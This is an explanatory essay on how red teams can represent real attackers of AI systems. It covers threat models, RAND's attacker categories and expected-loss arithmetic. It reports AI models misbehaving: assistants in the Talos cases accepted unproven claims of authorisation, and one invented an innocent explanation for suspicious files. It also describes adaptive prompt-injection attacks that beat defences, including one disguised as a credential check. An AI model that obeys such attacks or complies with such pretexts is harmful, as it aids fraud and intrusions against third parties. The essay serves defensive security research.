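# Making Red Teams Represent Real Adversaries

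## What it means for a red team to represent an adversary

A red team is a group that attacks a system with the owner's permission, so the owner can learn how well it would withstand a real enemy. Armed forces, banks, software companies and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use red teams. The test uses a stand-in for the real enemy, such as a hired contractor, a list of known attack prompts, or an AI model that generates attacks. What the owner learns depends on how closely the stand-in resembles the attackers the system will face.

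*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the test attacks poorly resembled those of a real adversary. The researchers examined two defences against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file so that an AI agent reading it will follow them instead of its user. One defence, Spotlighting, puts markers around trusted text and tells the model to attend to it. The other, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Against the fixed attacks that come with AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, the attackers' success rate was as low as 1%. The researchers then ran a search program that kept rewriting the attacks based on the results, and the rate rose above 95% for both defences. Human contestants in an online competition also broke both defences, hundreds of times in total. One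 successful attack presented the malicious steps as a credential check that the agent had to finish before it could do the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this attack, because the malicious steps appear to be part of the task.

The 1% was a correct measurement. It described an attacker who sends a known set of strings and never tries anything else.

The same thing still happens with newer defences. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), adapting attacks to a defence called SnapGuard raised their success rate against a web agent from 15.9% to 80.6%. With a different defence on the same agent, the rate rose only from 70.4% to 74.1%. The gap was larger for the defence that had looked stronger against unadapted attacks, which an owner would have less reason to test further.

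### Red teams and their relatives

In the official US definition, from the glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a red team is a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities". The aim is to improve security by showing what a successful attack would do and which defences work. A glossary from the University at Albany (2019) defines the red team more briefly as the "surrogate adversary".

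*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a Prussian tabletop war game of the early nineteenth century in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. In the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. The term also came to be used more loosely. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* counted devil's advocates as red teams too. A former member of US Central Command's red team, writing in War on the Rocks, describes the work there in 2012–2013 as an "internal audit of thought", meant to catch bad reasoning before it reached the war plans.

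An opposing force (OPFOR) is a military unit that plays the enemy in training or testing. The U.S. Army has several professional OPFORs, including the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment in the Mojave Desert, and describes the OPFOR as a "competitive sparring partner". Its job is to challenge the unit in training. A red team in computer security usually tries to learn something about a system, though the defenders may also get some practice.

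In a standard method of penetration testing, described in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, testers study a system with full knowledge of it, list its likely weaknesses, then find out which ones an attacker could exploit. A red team exercise is broader, because the team tries to compromise the organisation's mission or business and may telephone staff as well as attack software. The two overlap, since NIST also expects penetration testers to imitate adversaries. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) distinguishes them more sharply, treating red-teaming as the activity that models an adversary. In adversary emulation, which is narrower than red-teaming, testers follow the known behaviour of a particular attacker or type of attacker, and may pass over a flaw that attacker would be unlikely to use.

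AI red-teaming means testing an AI model, or a product built on one, by trying to make it cause or assist harm. Majumdar and his co-authors offer a working definition that doesn't mention an adversary. They describe it as structured testing to find flaws in AI systems, typically in a controlled setting and with the developer's help. Much AI red-teaming has in effect adopted the name without representing an adversary, and critics often fault it for lacking a realistic threat model (an explicit account of who attacks, what they want and what they can do).

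In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) want AI red teams to return to emulating adversaries, which they call "the defining feature of red-teaming". They argue that AI red-teaming is a branch of the older cybersecurity practice. Attackers take the easiest way in, whether the weakness lies in the model or in the ordinary software around it, so a team that attacks only the model does not behave like an attacker. Opponents of treating AI red-teaming as part of cybersecurity reply that AI differs in kind from software and that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a young field. That may be right about disclosure rules or bug bounties, but it does not change how attackers choose their way in.

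### Five ways to resemble an attacker

A red team can represent an adversary well in some respects and poorly in others. The five that matter most are capability, motivation, access, constraints and adaptation.

Capability covers skill, tools, money, time and computing power. One of the questions for planners in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* is whether the team's resources "realistically mirror those of the adversary". A team can be too weak or too strong. A volunteer with a free afternoon is much less capable than an intelligence service. A specialist with a research cluster is more capable than most fraudsters and will find attacks that no fraudster would have found. Capability also includes knowledge of the subject. Somebody who can talk a model into giving laboratory instructions may not know whether the instructions would work.

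An attacker's motivation determines what counts as success and how long they keep trying. Human testers can misjudge it through mirror-imaging, which the University at Albany's glossary defines as the biased assumption that an adversary shares the analyst's worldview, values and goals. Prompt lists can make a cruder mistake by including requests that don't help an adversary at all. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged that only one would clearly breach OpenAI's policy if the model complied. Giving dating tips helps no adversary, but it still counts towards the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that meet the test's definition of success.

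Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker access: the model's parameters and internal states, its outputs and the probabilities behind them, or its outputs alone. A tester who has the parameters reasonably represents an attacker on a model whose parameters anyone can download, but has far too much access to represent a customer of a hosted chatbot.

Constraints are the limits on what an attacker can do or will risk: cost, the chance of detection, and the number of tries before the provider closes the account. Red teams also have rules of engagement, which criminals don't follow. The number of tries alone can determine whether an attack succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, then at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt that succeeds once in a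 hundred tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. With the same prompt, model and attacker skill, the chance is only about 10% if the provider closes the account after ten tries.

Adaptation is the attacker's readiness to change method in response to the defence, and it is separate from skill. Highly skilled people may have written the prompts on a fixed list, but those prompts don't change in response to the defence being tested. Nasr and colleagues point out that such prompts worked against some earlier model when they were published. A developer can tune a defence to block every prompt on the list without making a new attack much harder.

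### Likeness for a stated use

A red team cannot match an adversary in every respect, and for some uses it should not try. Dunn (2020), an intelligence specialist at the US Army's training command, compares the Army's two sets of manuals for portraying an enemy. One set describes a composite enemy that combines the best tactics of forces around the world. The Army built the composite because no single real force had the equipment, organisation and tactics to challenge every task that a brigade may have to perform. The other set describes how Russia, North Korea, China and Iran would each fight. Dunn recommends the country manuals for rehearsing a mission against a known opponent, but considers them poorly suited to testing general proficiency, because one country's tactics may leave some of the brigade's tasks untested. The composite is better for that use, even though it is less faithful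 to any real army. Armed forces also check a stand-in for an enemy against intelligence about the real threat, a step called validation, which only makes sense once somebody has said what the stand-in is for.

Chouldechova and colleagues arrive at much the same point from statistics. They define a threat model for jailbreaking (getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent) as a triple (*s*, *D*, *C*). Here *s* is the true criterion of success, *D* is the distribution of goals that attackers pursue, and *C* is the set of conditions they work under, including their resources, information and constraints. In the simplest case, with one response per goal, the quantity of interest is

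α = Pr[*s*(*R*; *P*) = 1], with *P* drawn from *D*,

where *P* is a harmful request and *R* is the response that an attacker working under *C* obtains. An attack success rate is an estimate of α. Motivation enters through *s* and *D*, and the other four respects of likeness enter through *C*. Change any of them and the test estimates a different number, even if the percentage at the bottom of the page has the same name. A success rate with no stated threat model is an estimate of nothing in particular.

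### Three purposes, three kinds of attacker

One reason to commission a red team is to estimate how often the attackers a system is likely to meet will succeed. For this, the team should include different kinds of attackers in roughly their real-life proportions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of attempts come from casual users who succeed 2% of the time and 5% come from skilled attackers who succeed 60% of the time. The overall success rate is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.60, or 4.9%. A team of only skilled attackers would report a rate near 60%, and a team of only casual users would report about 2%, so neither would give a good estimate of the overall rate. The proportions have to come from a source other than the red team. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction between red-teaming, which identifies failures, and field testing, which shows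 how widespread they are in regular use.

An owner may instead want to bound the worst case, as when a single successful attack would be a disaster. The proportions then stop mattering, and the stand-in should be as strong as any attacker the owner has reason to fear. Nasr and colleagues go further and assume an attacker who knows the defence's design and has a large computing budget. They say they are studying only whether a defence is effective, not how hard any particular defence is to break. Their 95% figure therefore doesn't predict everyday abuse. Some everyday attackers probably do just paste in known strings, and the fixed list represents them reasonably well.

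A successful attack proves that the defence can fail, but a failed attack shows only that this team did not break it in the time available. The red team's best result is therefore a lower bound on the worst case, since a stronger adversary could do more. To claim that it is also an upper bound, the owner needs to show that no relevant adversary is stronger than the team was.

A red team has the least need to resemble a real adversary when it is exploring, or searching for flaws that nobody yet knows about. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this kind of red-teaming as an "existence proof", meaning that it produces examples of bad behaviour without trying to measure how common they are. Coverage matters most here. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) infers from current practice that AI red-teaming mainly aims at a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface", the whole range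 of ways it could do harm. A hobbyist, a random prompt generator or a rival model may each find a new flaw, and the flaw is real whoever found it. Even Sinha and colleagues, who argue for realistic adversaries, allow speculative threat models for discovering new techniques.

So a convenient proxy can be useful for exploration, but its success rate can mislead when it is used to estimate risk. A low rate from a weak proxy is falsely reassuring if the owner treats it as a bound on the worst case. The rate may also be too low or too high as an estimate of ordinary risk, and the owner cannot tell which without knowledge of the real attackers.

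### Red-teaming as a review of the whole system

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta would regard much of this as too narrow. They see red-teaming as an exercise in critical thinking, which cybersecurity and then AI turned into a contest to break things. They want teams to include lawyers, managers and ethicists as well as engineers, and to ask what the organisation has done, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in the real world. The teams would review both the model and the whole system, following the system through seven stages from inception to retirement. At the system level, they would ask whether the project needs AI at all, where the data came from, whether anyone will notice when performance drifts, and what happens to the stored data after the system closes down. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue that AI companies that test only a finished product lose the benefit of asking these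 questions early.

This complaint about what AI red teams overlook is persuasive. Many failures involve no attacker, and even a team that imitates an attacker well won't discover that a system's designers chose the wrong problem. The history of red teaming only partly supports the complaint. Devil's advocates have a respectable place in that history, but the red pieces in Kriegsspiel represented the enemy.

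Adversaries also matter at nearly every stage of their own review. They ask how attackers might exploit the deployed system and who might poison the training data or tamper with the outside code it depends on. Threat modelling is one of their six recommendations. A committee can list such questions, but it needs some picture of the attackers to answer them. To learn which of the listed failures an adversary with given means could cause, it also needs a test that portrays that adversary realistically. The owner can learn from the broad review where an adversary matters, but portraying that adversary is a separate job. It requires care partly because, as Majumdar and colleagues remark, real-world attacks are often less sophisticated than the ones in academic papers.

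## Choosing which attackers to represent

A usable description of an attacker specifies their skill, money, time, access and goal, how much cost and exposure they will tolerate, and when they will give up or switch to another target. A planner who asks a red team to imitate "a sophisticated attacker" leaves most of this out. In *Introduction to Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation*, a seminar for US government testers, Wells and Hoover (2016) likewise describe a threat by its intent and actors as well as its capabilities.

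A description of an attacker is more useful if it includes numbers. Suppose two people with ordinary programming skills run a refund scam. They have $500 a month, no contacts inside the chatbot's provider, and only their evenings to work. They don't mind losing accounts, but they won't use their own names. If a week's work brings in nothing, they move to another chatbot. A red team can follow that description, and a reviewer can check afterwards whether the team did.

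The giving-up point is easy to forget, because red teamers don't have one of their own: they work until the contract ends. A real attacker, on a simple model, keeps going only while

*pG* > *c* + *qL*,

where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *G* is the gain from success, *c* is the cost of an attempt, *q* is the chance of exposure and *L* is what exposure would cost. Say that each successful scam brings in $200, each attempt costs $1, and exposure costs nothing. The scammers break even when one attempt in 200 works. If a new defence cuts their success rate from 2% to 0.4%, the expected take per attempt falls from $4 to 80 cents, and they stop. A red team would carry on, succeed about once in 250 tries, and report that it had broken the defence. The report would be accurate, and the defence would still have got rid of the scammers. They may leave even earlier, while they are still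 making money, if another chatbot pays better.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) accounted for this sort of reluctance in its estimates. RAND asked experts how feasible various attacks were, and a high score required that the attacker be both able and willing to carry out the attack, given the cost and risk.

### How motive changes the test

Four attackers might all use the same jailbreak and still call for different tests.

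A fraudster wants money from many victims and needs only adequate text. Few of the requests look criminal, since a bank's letter about a late payment is ordinary business writing. A test that asks the model to "write a scam" measures refusals of a request the fraudster doesn't need to make. It is more useful to compare the cost of each usable message, including the cost of replacing closed accounts, with what the message earns.

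An influence operator tries to change what many people believe, or what they think others believe, and may work at it for months. Most of the posts would be harmless if an ordinary person had written them. The harm comes from volume and false identities, so graders who look at one response at a time will miss it. The red team would have to run a group of invented personas for several weeks and see whether the provider connects the accounts. Such operators routinely lose some accounts, but being traced to the sponsor is a serious setback. Even a good test covers only the production of the material, because its effect on readers depends on platforms and audiences outside the test.

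A state spy wants one particular thing, such as the weights of a particular model (the learned numbers that make it work). No other target will do, so a stronger defence may delay the spy without sending them elsewhere. Exposure seriously harms a spy's work, because a technique that one victim discovers soon stops working on others. The test therefore has to give the red team enough time to work patiently, and it has to record whether the defenders noticed anything. A red team might count a noisy break-in on the second day as a success, even though a spy might consider it a failure.

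A lone person seeking mass harm may need to succeed only once and may not care what happens afterwards, but discovery before the attack would end the plan. This person may well have little money and nobody to ask, and may be unable to tell a correct instruction from a wrong one. The owner needs to know whether the model would give such a person one complete route that works, and an average success rate over many requests is not much help in answering that. Testing it requires experts to judge the answers and, as in trials with novices, people with the attacker's level of skill to try using them.

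These are sketches, and planners should correct them against records of real misuse.

### RAND's five categories of attack

RAND devised a scale of attacker capability for the theft of model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reused it for the theft of techniques and design know-how. The scale includes quantities and has five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5. Each covers operations roughly as capable as the one described in its row, or less capable.

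| Category | People and time | Budget for the operation | What the attackers start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional security expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target | Many hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers making completely untargeted attacks |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security specialist, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, but no access | Many individual professional hackers; capable groups on untargeted or low-priority jobs |
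| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, but no access; or an insider with far less money and skill but significant access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields, for a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
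| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades, with the same state resources | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

The scale classifies operations, so one organisation can appear in several rows. A capable criminal group belongs in OC2 when it attacks whoever is vulnerable and in OC3 when it concentrates on one company. Each of the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but reserves OC5 for very few targets. A planner who chooses to represent "a state" therefore still has to decide how much that state wants what the owner has.

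RAND treats the categories as thresholds along a continuum and defines them cumulatively, so an OC4 operation can do everything an OC3 operation can. It acknowledges that a single scale simplifies attackers who differ in funding, expertise, staff and access. The simplification is most visible in OC3, which contains both criminal gangs and insiders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep them together because defending against either takes a similar investment, though the specific measures overlap only partly. Representing both takes two separate red teams, one that starts outside with good tools and one that starts with a staff login and a fair idea of where the company keeps things. An owner who has tested only against outsiders can't say that the system withstands OC3.

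The budgets leave out what the attackers already own. RAND points out that a state with existing tools and infrastructure pays much less for one more operation than the full cost of developing the capability. Giving a newly hired red team ten million dollars therefore would not make it as capable as an OC4 attacker.

The scale doesn't measure subject knowledge, which matters when the threat is misuse of a model. A virologist who has never hacked anything would rate OC1 or lower, yet might be a chatbot's most worrying user. Planners need to record separately what the attacker knows about the harm itself.

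### The attackers in frontier safety frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks are documents in which AI developers promise stronger protections as their models become more capable. RAND argues that these promises work only if both staff and outsiders understand what security the protections actually provide, which requires some agreement about the attackers.

In the 2025 versions of their safety frameworks, AI developers described attackers partly by type of organisation and partly by level of knowledge. For the theft of model weights, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams among the attackers that one of its security standards should stop, but left out state programmes that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework referred to RAND's security levels, each of which corresponds to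 an attacker's operational capacity. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both described people with a basic technical background whom a model might help to make a weapon.

That last description specifies only the attacker's knowledge, so the tester has to decide the rest, such as time and money. Someone with a science degree and a weekend is a different attacker from someone with the same degree, $50,000 and two years. The tester also needs to check which version of a framework is in force, because developers revise these frameworks often.

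### Fitting the red team to the category

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a research agenda, proposes writing red-team requirements for each attacker category from OC3 to OC5. In these exercises, the red team would attack the AI company itself, to steal weights or research secrets or to sabotage important computing jobs. A specification might set the team's size and depth of expertise, the length of the exercise, how much internal code the team sees at the start and how complex its malware may be. It would also set permissions, such as whether the team may deceive staff or test physical security. Gekker and colleagues want the person-years and operating budgets in writing, because vague guidance allows a company to underfund the exercise and still claim to have complied.

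A red team can have far less labor than the attackers it represents. Five people working for four weeks provide 20 person-weeks of work, while RAND's upper limit for OC4 is 100 people for a year, about 260 times as much. Skill and good tools can make up some of the difference, but a company that calls the smaller exercise a test against state hackers should explain that claim to its readers.

According to Gekker and colleagues, commercial red teams are generally available for OC3 and some OC4 attackers, often at a high price, but no commercial service can fully simulate OC5. They suggest giving the team some of what a state would have spent years acquiring, such as an insider's credentials, full knowledge of the system, physical access to a building, or the network access an attacker gets from a zero-day (a software flaw the defenders don't yet know about). This is a sensible shortcut, but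 it tests what happens after the attacker gets in, not whether the defenders would have caught the attacker on the way. The team also still has to work out what a state would do with the access.

Gekker and colleagues list what a standard should specify but don't yet specify it, so a company can't look up how many people an OC4 exercise needs. The categories will also need updating, since the same agenda describes AI tools that speed up finding software flaws and shorten attacks. RAND defines its categories by equivalent capability, so one person whose AI agents do the work of ten professionals may no longer belong in OC2.

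Gekker and several co-authors on the agenda work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI laboratories. The judgement that commercial teams fall short of OC5 therefore comes partly from people who know the red-teaming market from the inside and would gain from its growth. They disclose that the proposal could enlarge Irregular's market, and RAND gave the disclosure to the independent reviewers. The experts consulted for the agenda ranked red-team specifications second for cost-effectiveness, which weighs importance against effort and existing work, but did not rank them among the ten most important priorities.

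### The likeliest attacker or the strongest

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who oversees realistic testing of US military systems, told test planners in 2018 that an "advanced cyber threat is appropriate for all systems" (DOT&E, 2018). DOT&E's cyber testing guidebook of February 2025 keeps this rule.

DOT&E's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014) ranked the cyber threat alongside missiles and artillery, which military tests had represented for decades, and warned that even a brief exchange of data gives an attacker an opportunity. On that view, even a minor connected system should be tested against a serious opponent. An enemy can also save its best attacks for wartime, so the attacks a weapon faces in peacetime are a poor guide to those it will face in battle.

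Elsewhere the Pentagon lets the threat vary. SIGNAL, a defence magazine, describes a five-step method for setting cyber requirements. Officials select the system's mission type, the tier of adversary it is likely to face, how much it depends on computers and networks, and how bad its loss would be, then use these to determine a risk category. Slides published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, list four tiers of adversary: nascent, limited, moderate and advanced. SERC's *Developmental Test and Evaluation and Cyberattack Resilient Systems* (2022) adds a fifth, extreme. Nascent adversaries have little or no organised cyber capability, while advanced ones can run long operations that combine several kinds of intelligence to get into valuable networks.

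The method in the NDIA slides selects the most capable attacker relevant to the system, not necessarily the likeliest one. For some systems, that attacker may be weak. The method determines which attackers engineers must build the system to survive, while DOT&E's rule determines which attackers it faces in testing. If both were applied, a radio built to withstand limited attackers could be tested against an advanced one. The builders could fairly object that nobody had asked them to design for that, but the commander who has to use the radio might still want to know the result.

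Critics of testing against the strongest attacker say it misdirects effort when weak attackers do most of the harm. There is good evidence that weak methods often suffice. A presentation on Pentagon cyber testing, published by NDIA (2021), described the tested systems as vulnerable "typically to low level threat tactics". DOT&E's report for the 2022 financial year described major disruptions to military missions from relatively simple attacks by radio. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even OC1 could feasibly steal AI research in several ways, including by using exposed passwords, exploiting misconfigured systems and deceiving staff. An owner whose staff are easily tricked into giving out passwords by phone will learn little from a year of imitating a state's custom-built tools.

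Strong attackers also use exposed passwords, so a strong red team can find the easy routes as well as the hard ones, which partly answers the objection. A weak team can't find the hard routes, and these make up a sizable share of the total. RAND examined 38 ways to steal model weights in 2024 and judged eight likely to be feasible for attackers at OC4 or OC5 but not for anyone below. A team at OC3 or lower would leave about a fifth of the 38 untested.

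The objection still holds where money and goals are concerned. Hiring rare specialists to find a misconfigured server is expensive, and once they find one, they may use it to get in and never try the other entrances. A team pursuing a spy's goal has no reason to learn how cheaply a fraudster could produce a thousand messages. Where easy attacks still work, it makes sense to start with a cheaper team, fix what it finds, and bring in the specialists once the easy attacks stop working. An owner has less freedom to wait if a single successful attack would be disastrous.

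A blanket rule can also hide what happened in a test. The Navy's test force, OPTEVFOR, includes the 2025 guidebook in the guidance it follows, but its own *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025) says a test's scope may range from a full evaluation to a limited risk assessment, depending partly on resources. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* for 2019 reported a widening gap between Pentagon red teams and the states they portray. A test labeled "advanced" can still use a moderate attacker, which is worse than a moderate test labeled as such, because readers will trust the result more than they should.

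### A worked example of expected loss

An owner can make the disagreement more definite by estimating how much harm each kind of attacker does in a year. For attackers of type *i*,

expected yearly loss = *nᵢ* × *pᵢ* × *hᵢ*,

where *nᵢ* is the number of attempts a year, *pᵢ* is the chance that one succeeds and *hᵢ* is the harm from a success. With invented numbers, in arbitrary units of harm:

| Attacker | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected yearly loss |
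|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| Criminals | 50 | 0.05 | 20 | 50 |
| A state | 2 | 0.5 | 500 | 500 |

Novices make about 95% of the attempts but account for 1 of the 551 units of expected loss, so a red team made up only of novices would measure about 0.2% of that loss.

Now suppose that the system and the state's skill stay the same, but the state attacks only 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years. The expected loss from its attacks falls from 500 to 5. The total is then 56, of which criminals cause 50, so they become the obvious attackers to represent. With these figures, the state causes more expected loss than the criminals whenever it attacks more than once in five years, since 0.2 × 0.5 × 500 = 50. The choice between two quite different red teams therefore depends on the estimate of how often the state attacks.

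Spending money on a smaller row may prevent more loss than spending it on the largest. In the original figures, with the state at 500, halving the criminals' chance of success would save 25 units a year. If the same sum would reduce the state's chance only from 0.50 to 0.49, it would save 10. The owner might reasonably fix the criminals' route first, even though the state causes nine-tenths of the loss.

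An owner who could not survive a single loss of 500 units has to consider more than the average loss. If the state makes 0.02 attempts a year, each with an even chance of success, it has about a 1% chance of succeeding in a given year and nearly a 10% chance over a decade.

One type of attacker can also change the risk from another. If a skilled attacker publishes a working jailbreak and the novices' chance of success rises from 0.001 to 0.05, the expected loss from novices rises from 1 to 50, the same as from the criminals. An owner who relied on the first table would have ignored the novices.

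How often a state attacks is the most important number in the example and among the hardest to find out. The experts RAND interviewed agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower categories. Many of the national security specialists among them said the public never hears of the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they know about, so a count of detected attacks will be too low. RAND also cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, but turning a total like that into a rate for one AI company requires knowing what the agencies were after.

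## Gathering intelligence on people who attack or misuse AI

Estimates of how often each kind of attacker strikes, and how well they do, must be based on evidence about real attackers. Security professionals call this information, once checked, threat intelligence. For AI, it comes from several sources, each of them partial. AI companies can read what people typed into their own chatbots, security firms examine computers that attackers broke into, and government agencies hear from victims who come forward. A planner who relies on only one source will build a red team that resembles only the attackers who appear in it.

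### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, published a study of attackers' prompt logs, the records AI tools keep of users' requests. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini all store these logs on the user's computer. A Talos researcher told Axios that the attackers had exposed theirs online by mistake (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026). This evidence is unusually direct and covers several companies' models. For some attackers, it also includes the tools they built and the data they stole.

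Talos sorted the cases into three groups: people using AI to write malicious software, people using it to expand criminal campaigns, and people hunting for software flaws to report or sell. It judged several operators' programming ability separately from their ability to run an operation, and the two often differed. For example, it rated one person running a bulk email scheme as an intermediate-to-advanced mail operator but at best an intermediate programmer.

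The models' safeguards gave little protection. Talos found that most people simply claimed to have permission, to own the target or to be taking part in a hacking competition, and the model went ahead. Some split a task across several sessions. One fraudster saved a standing claim of authorisation in the assistant's memory to avoid arguing the point again in each new session. Talos found no elaborate jailbreaks. In the bulk email case, the model first objected that the plan was "phishing-adjacent" because the recipients had never signed up. When the operator replied that they were former members of the operator's own website, the model accepted this without proof. It even made up an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies.

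Models sometimes refused. A person who knew little about programming got one to write a tool for flooding websites with traffic from hijacked devices. The model began to resist as the requests grew more suspicious, but by then it had written the basic tool, and the person seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. A Spanish-speaking operator who wanted to attack apps inside Telegram, a messaging service, met refusals and switched to an uncensored model (one without safeguards), which did the work quickly. The operator's AI agent copied at least one app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users.

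Skill still mattered a great deal. Talos found that novices could produce malicious tools that worked but could rarely improve them. A French-speaking operator of middling ability did better, using AI to turn public research on a known flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords and keys. The operator collected data from 54 of the 9,180 machines on the target list, or about 0.6%, but an attacker can accept a success rate that low when each attempt takes almost no effort. More skilled operators, using a toolkit called Hephaestus, ran campaigns for months with no human action between the first look at a target and lasting access to it. They divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the whole plan, and Talos found little or no sign that the models refused.

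The Talos study is good evidence that these methods exist and work, but it can't establish how common they are. Talos describes its collection as "a significant corpus" but doesn't say how many logs or people it includes, so readers can't convert a phrase like "most actors" into a percentage. The sample also consists of people careless enough to leave their files exposed. Some may have been honest testers. One followed the written rules of a real bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, while others were harder to classify. A log may also record a request without its result. For example, Talos could confirm that an AI drafted a series of political teaser emails for a mobile game, but not that anybody sent them.

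### Accounts that AI companies have banned

AI companies see far more users than Talos could, though each sees only its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, its seven areas of harm include cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. The attackers included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters, and some Chinese undergraduates who developed ways to attack software flaws in what CyberScoop calls an "exploit foundry". A planner who considered only gangs and governments would have missed the undergraduates. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* mentions further cases tied to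 Iran and Yemen.

A separate Anthropic analysis covers 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that the most common use was offensive tooling, such as writing malware, at 67.3% of accounts, or about 560. That figure may not reflect the share of attackers who use AI this way, because someone who opens a new account after each ban is counted several times. Anthropic also found the accounts partly with automated safeguards, which are likely to catch a request for malware more readily than a request for an ordinary-looking email.

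Anthropic and Talos seem to disagree about how much an attacker's skill matters. Talos concluded that existing skill largely determines what AI adds. Anthropic concluded that orchestration, meaning how attackers coordinate the AI's work, now separates high-risk from low-risk attackers better than technical skill does. CyberScoop went further, summarising the September report as saying that AI had removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since directing a dozen agents through a break-in is also a skill. The Talos cases fit the more modest claim that AI makes up for weak programming better than for not knowing how to run an operation. The French speaker knew how to run one and got results. The attacker with the hijacked televisions had a clear aim and an AI to write the code, but still spent much of the time stuck.

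OpenAI's cases show that only a small part of an operation may pass through any one model. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) reports that attackers typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages. In the October 2025 edition, a likely Russian influence operation that OpenAI had dealt with before returned and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI could read those prompts, but any finished video was on another company's service. Scammers in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) used ChatGPT for much less, to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker.

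### Break-ins run by AI agents

Security firms often arrive after a break-in, so they learn what attackers did to a victim, even when no company was monitoring the AI model the attackers used. Google has an unusually wide view because it runs its own AI service, tracks hacking groups and owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins. Mandiant spent over 500,000 hours on these investigations in 2025, according to its *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

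In September 2026, Google's analysts thought that the more advanced attackers were beginning to move from simple prompting to AI agents. One criminal had already used several agents to build and launch a large password-stealing campaign in under six hours, CyberInsider reported from Google's findings. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (30 October 2026) describes highly automated intrusions by attackers using ARTEX and similar frameworks. ARTEX is a set of AI agents for penetration testing that can plan and carry out a break-in. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. In it, the analysts judged that attacks by AI agents had crossed "a significant threshold", with attackers increasingly deploying autonomous groups of agents.

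The security company CrowdStrike has published the fullest figures on one such campaign. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a Chinese-linked espionage group, which CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, began using ARTEX on 17 October. In 11 days the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecom providers and US defence companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group got inside nine of them. ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. A human operator stepped in at decision points. When one route failed, the agents tried another, but their techniques were familiar. Against a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent login keys from a 2022 data export, and nobody appeared to have changed the keys since.

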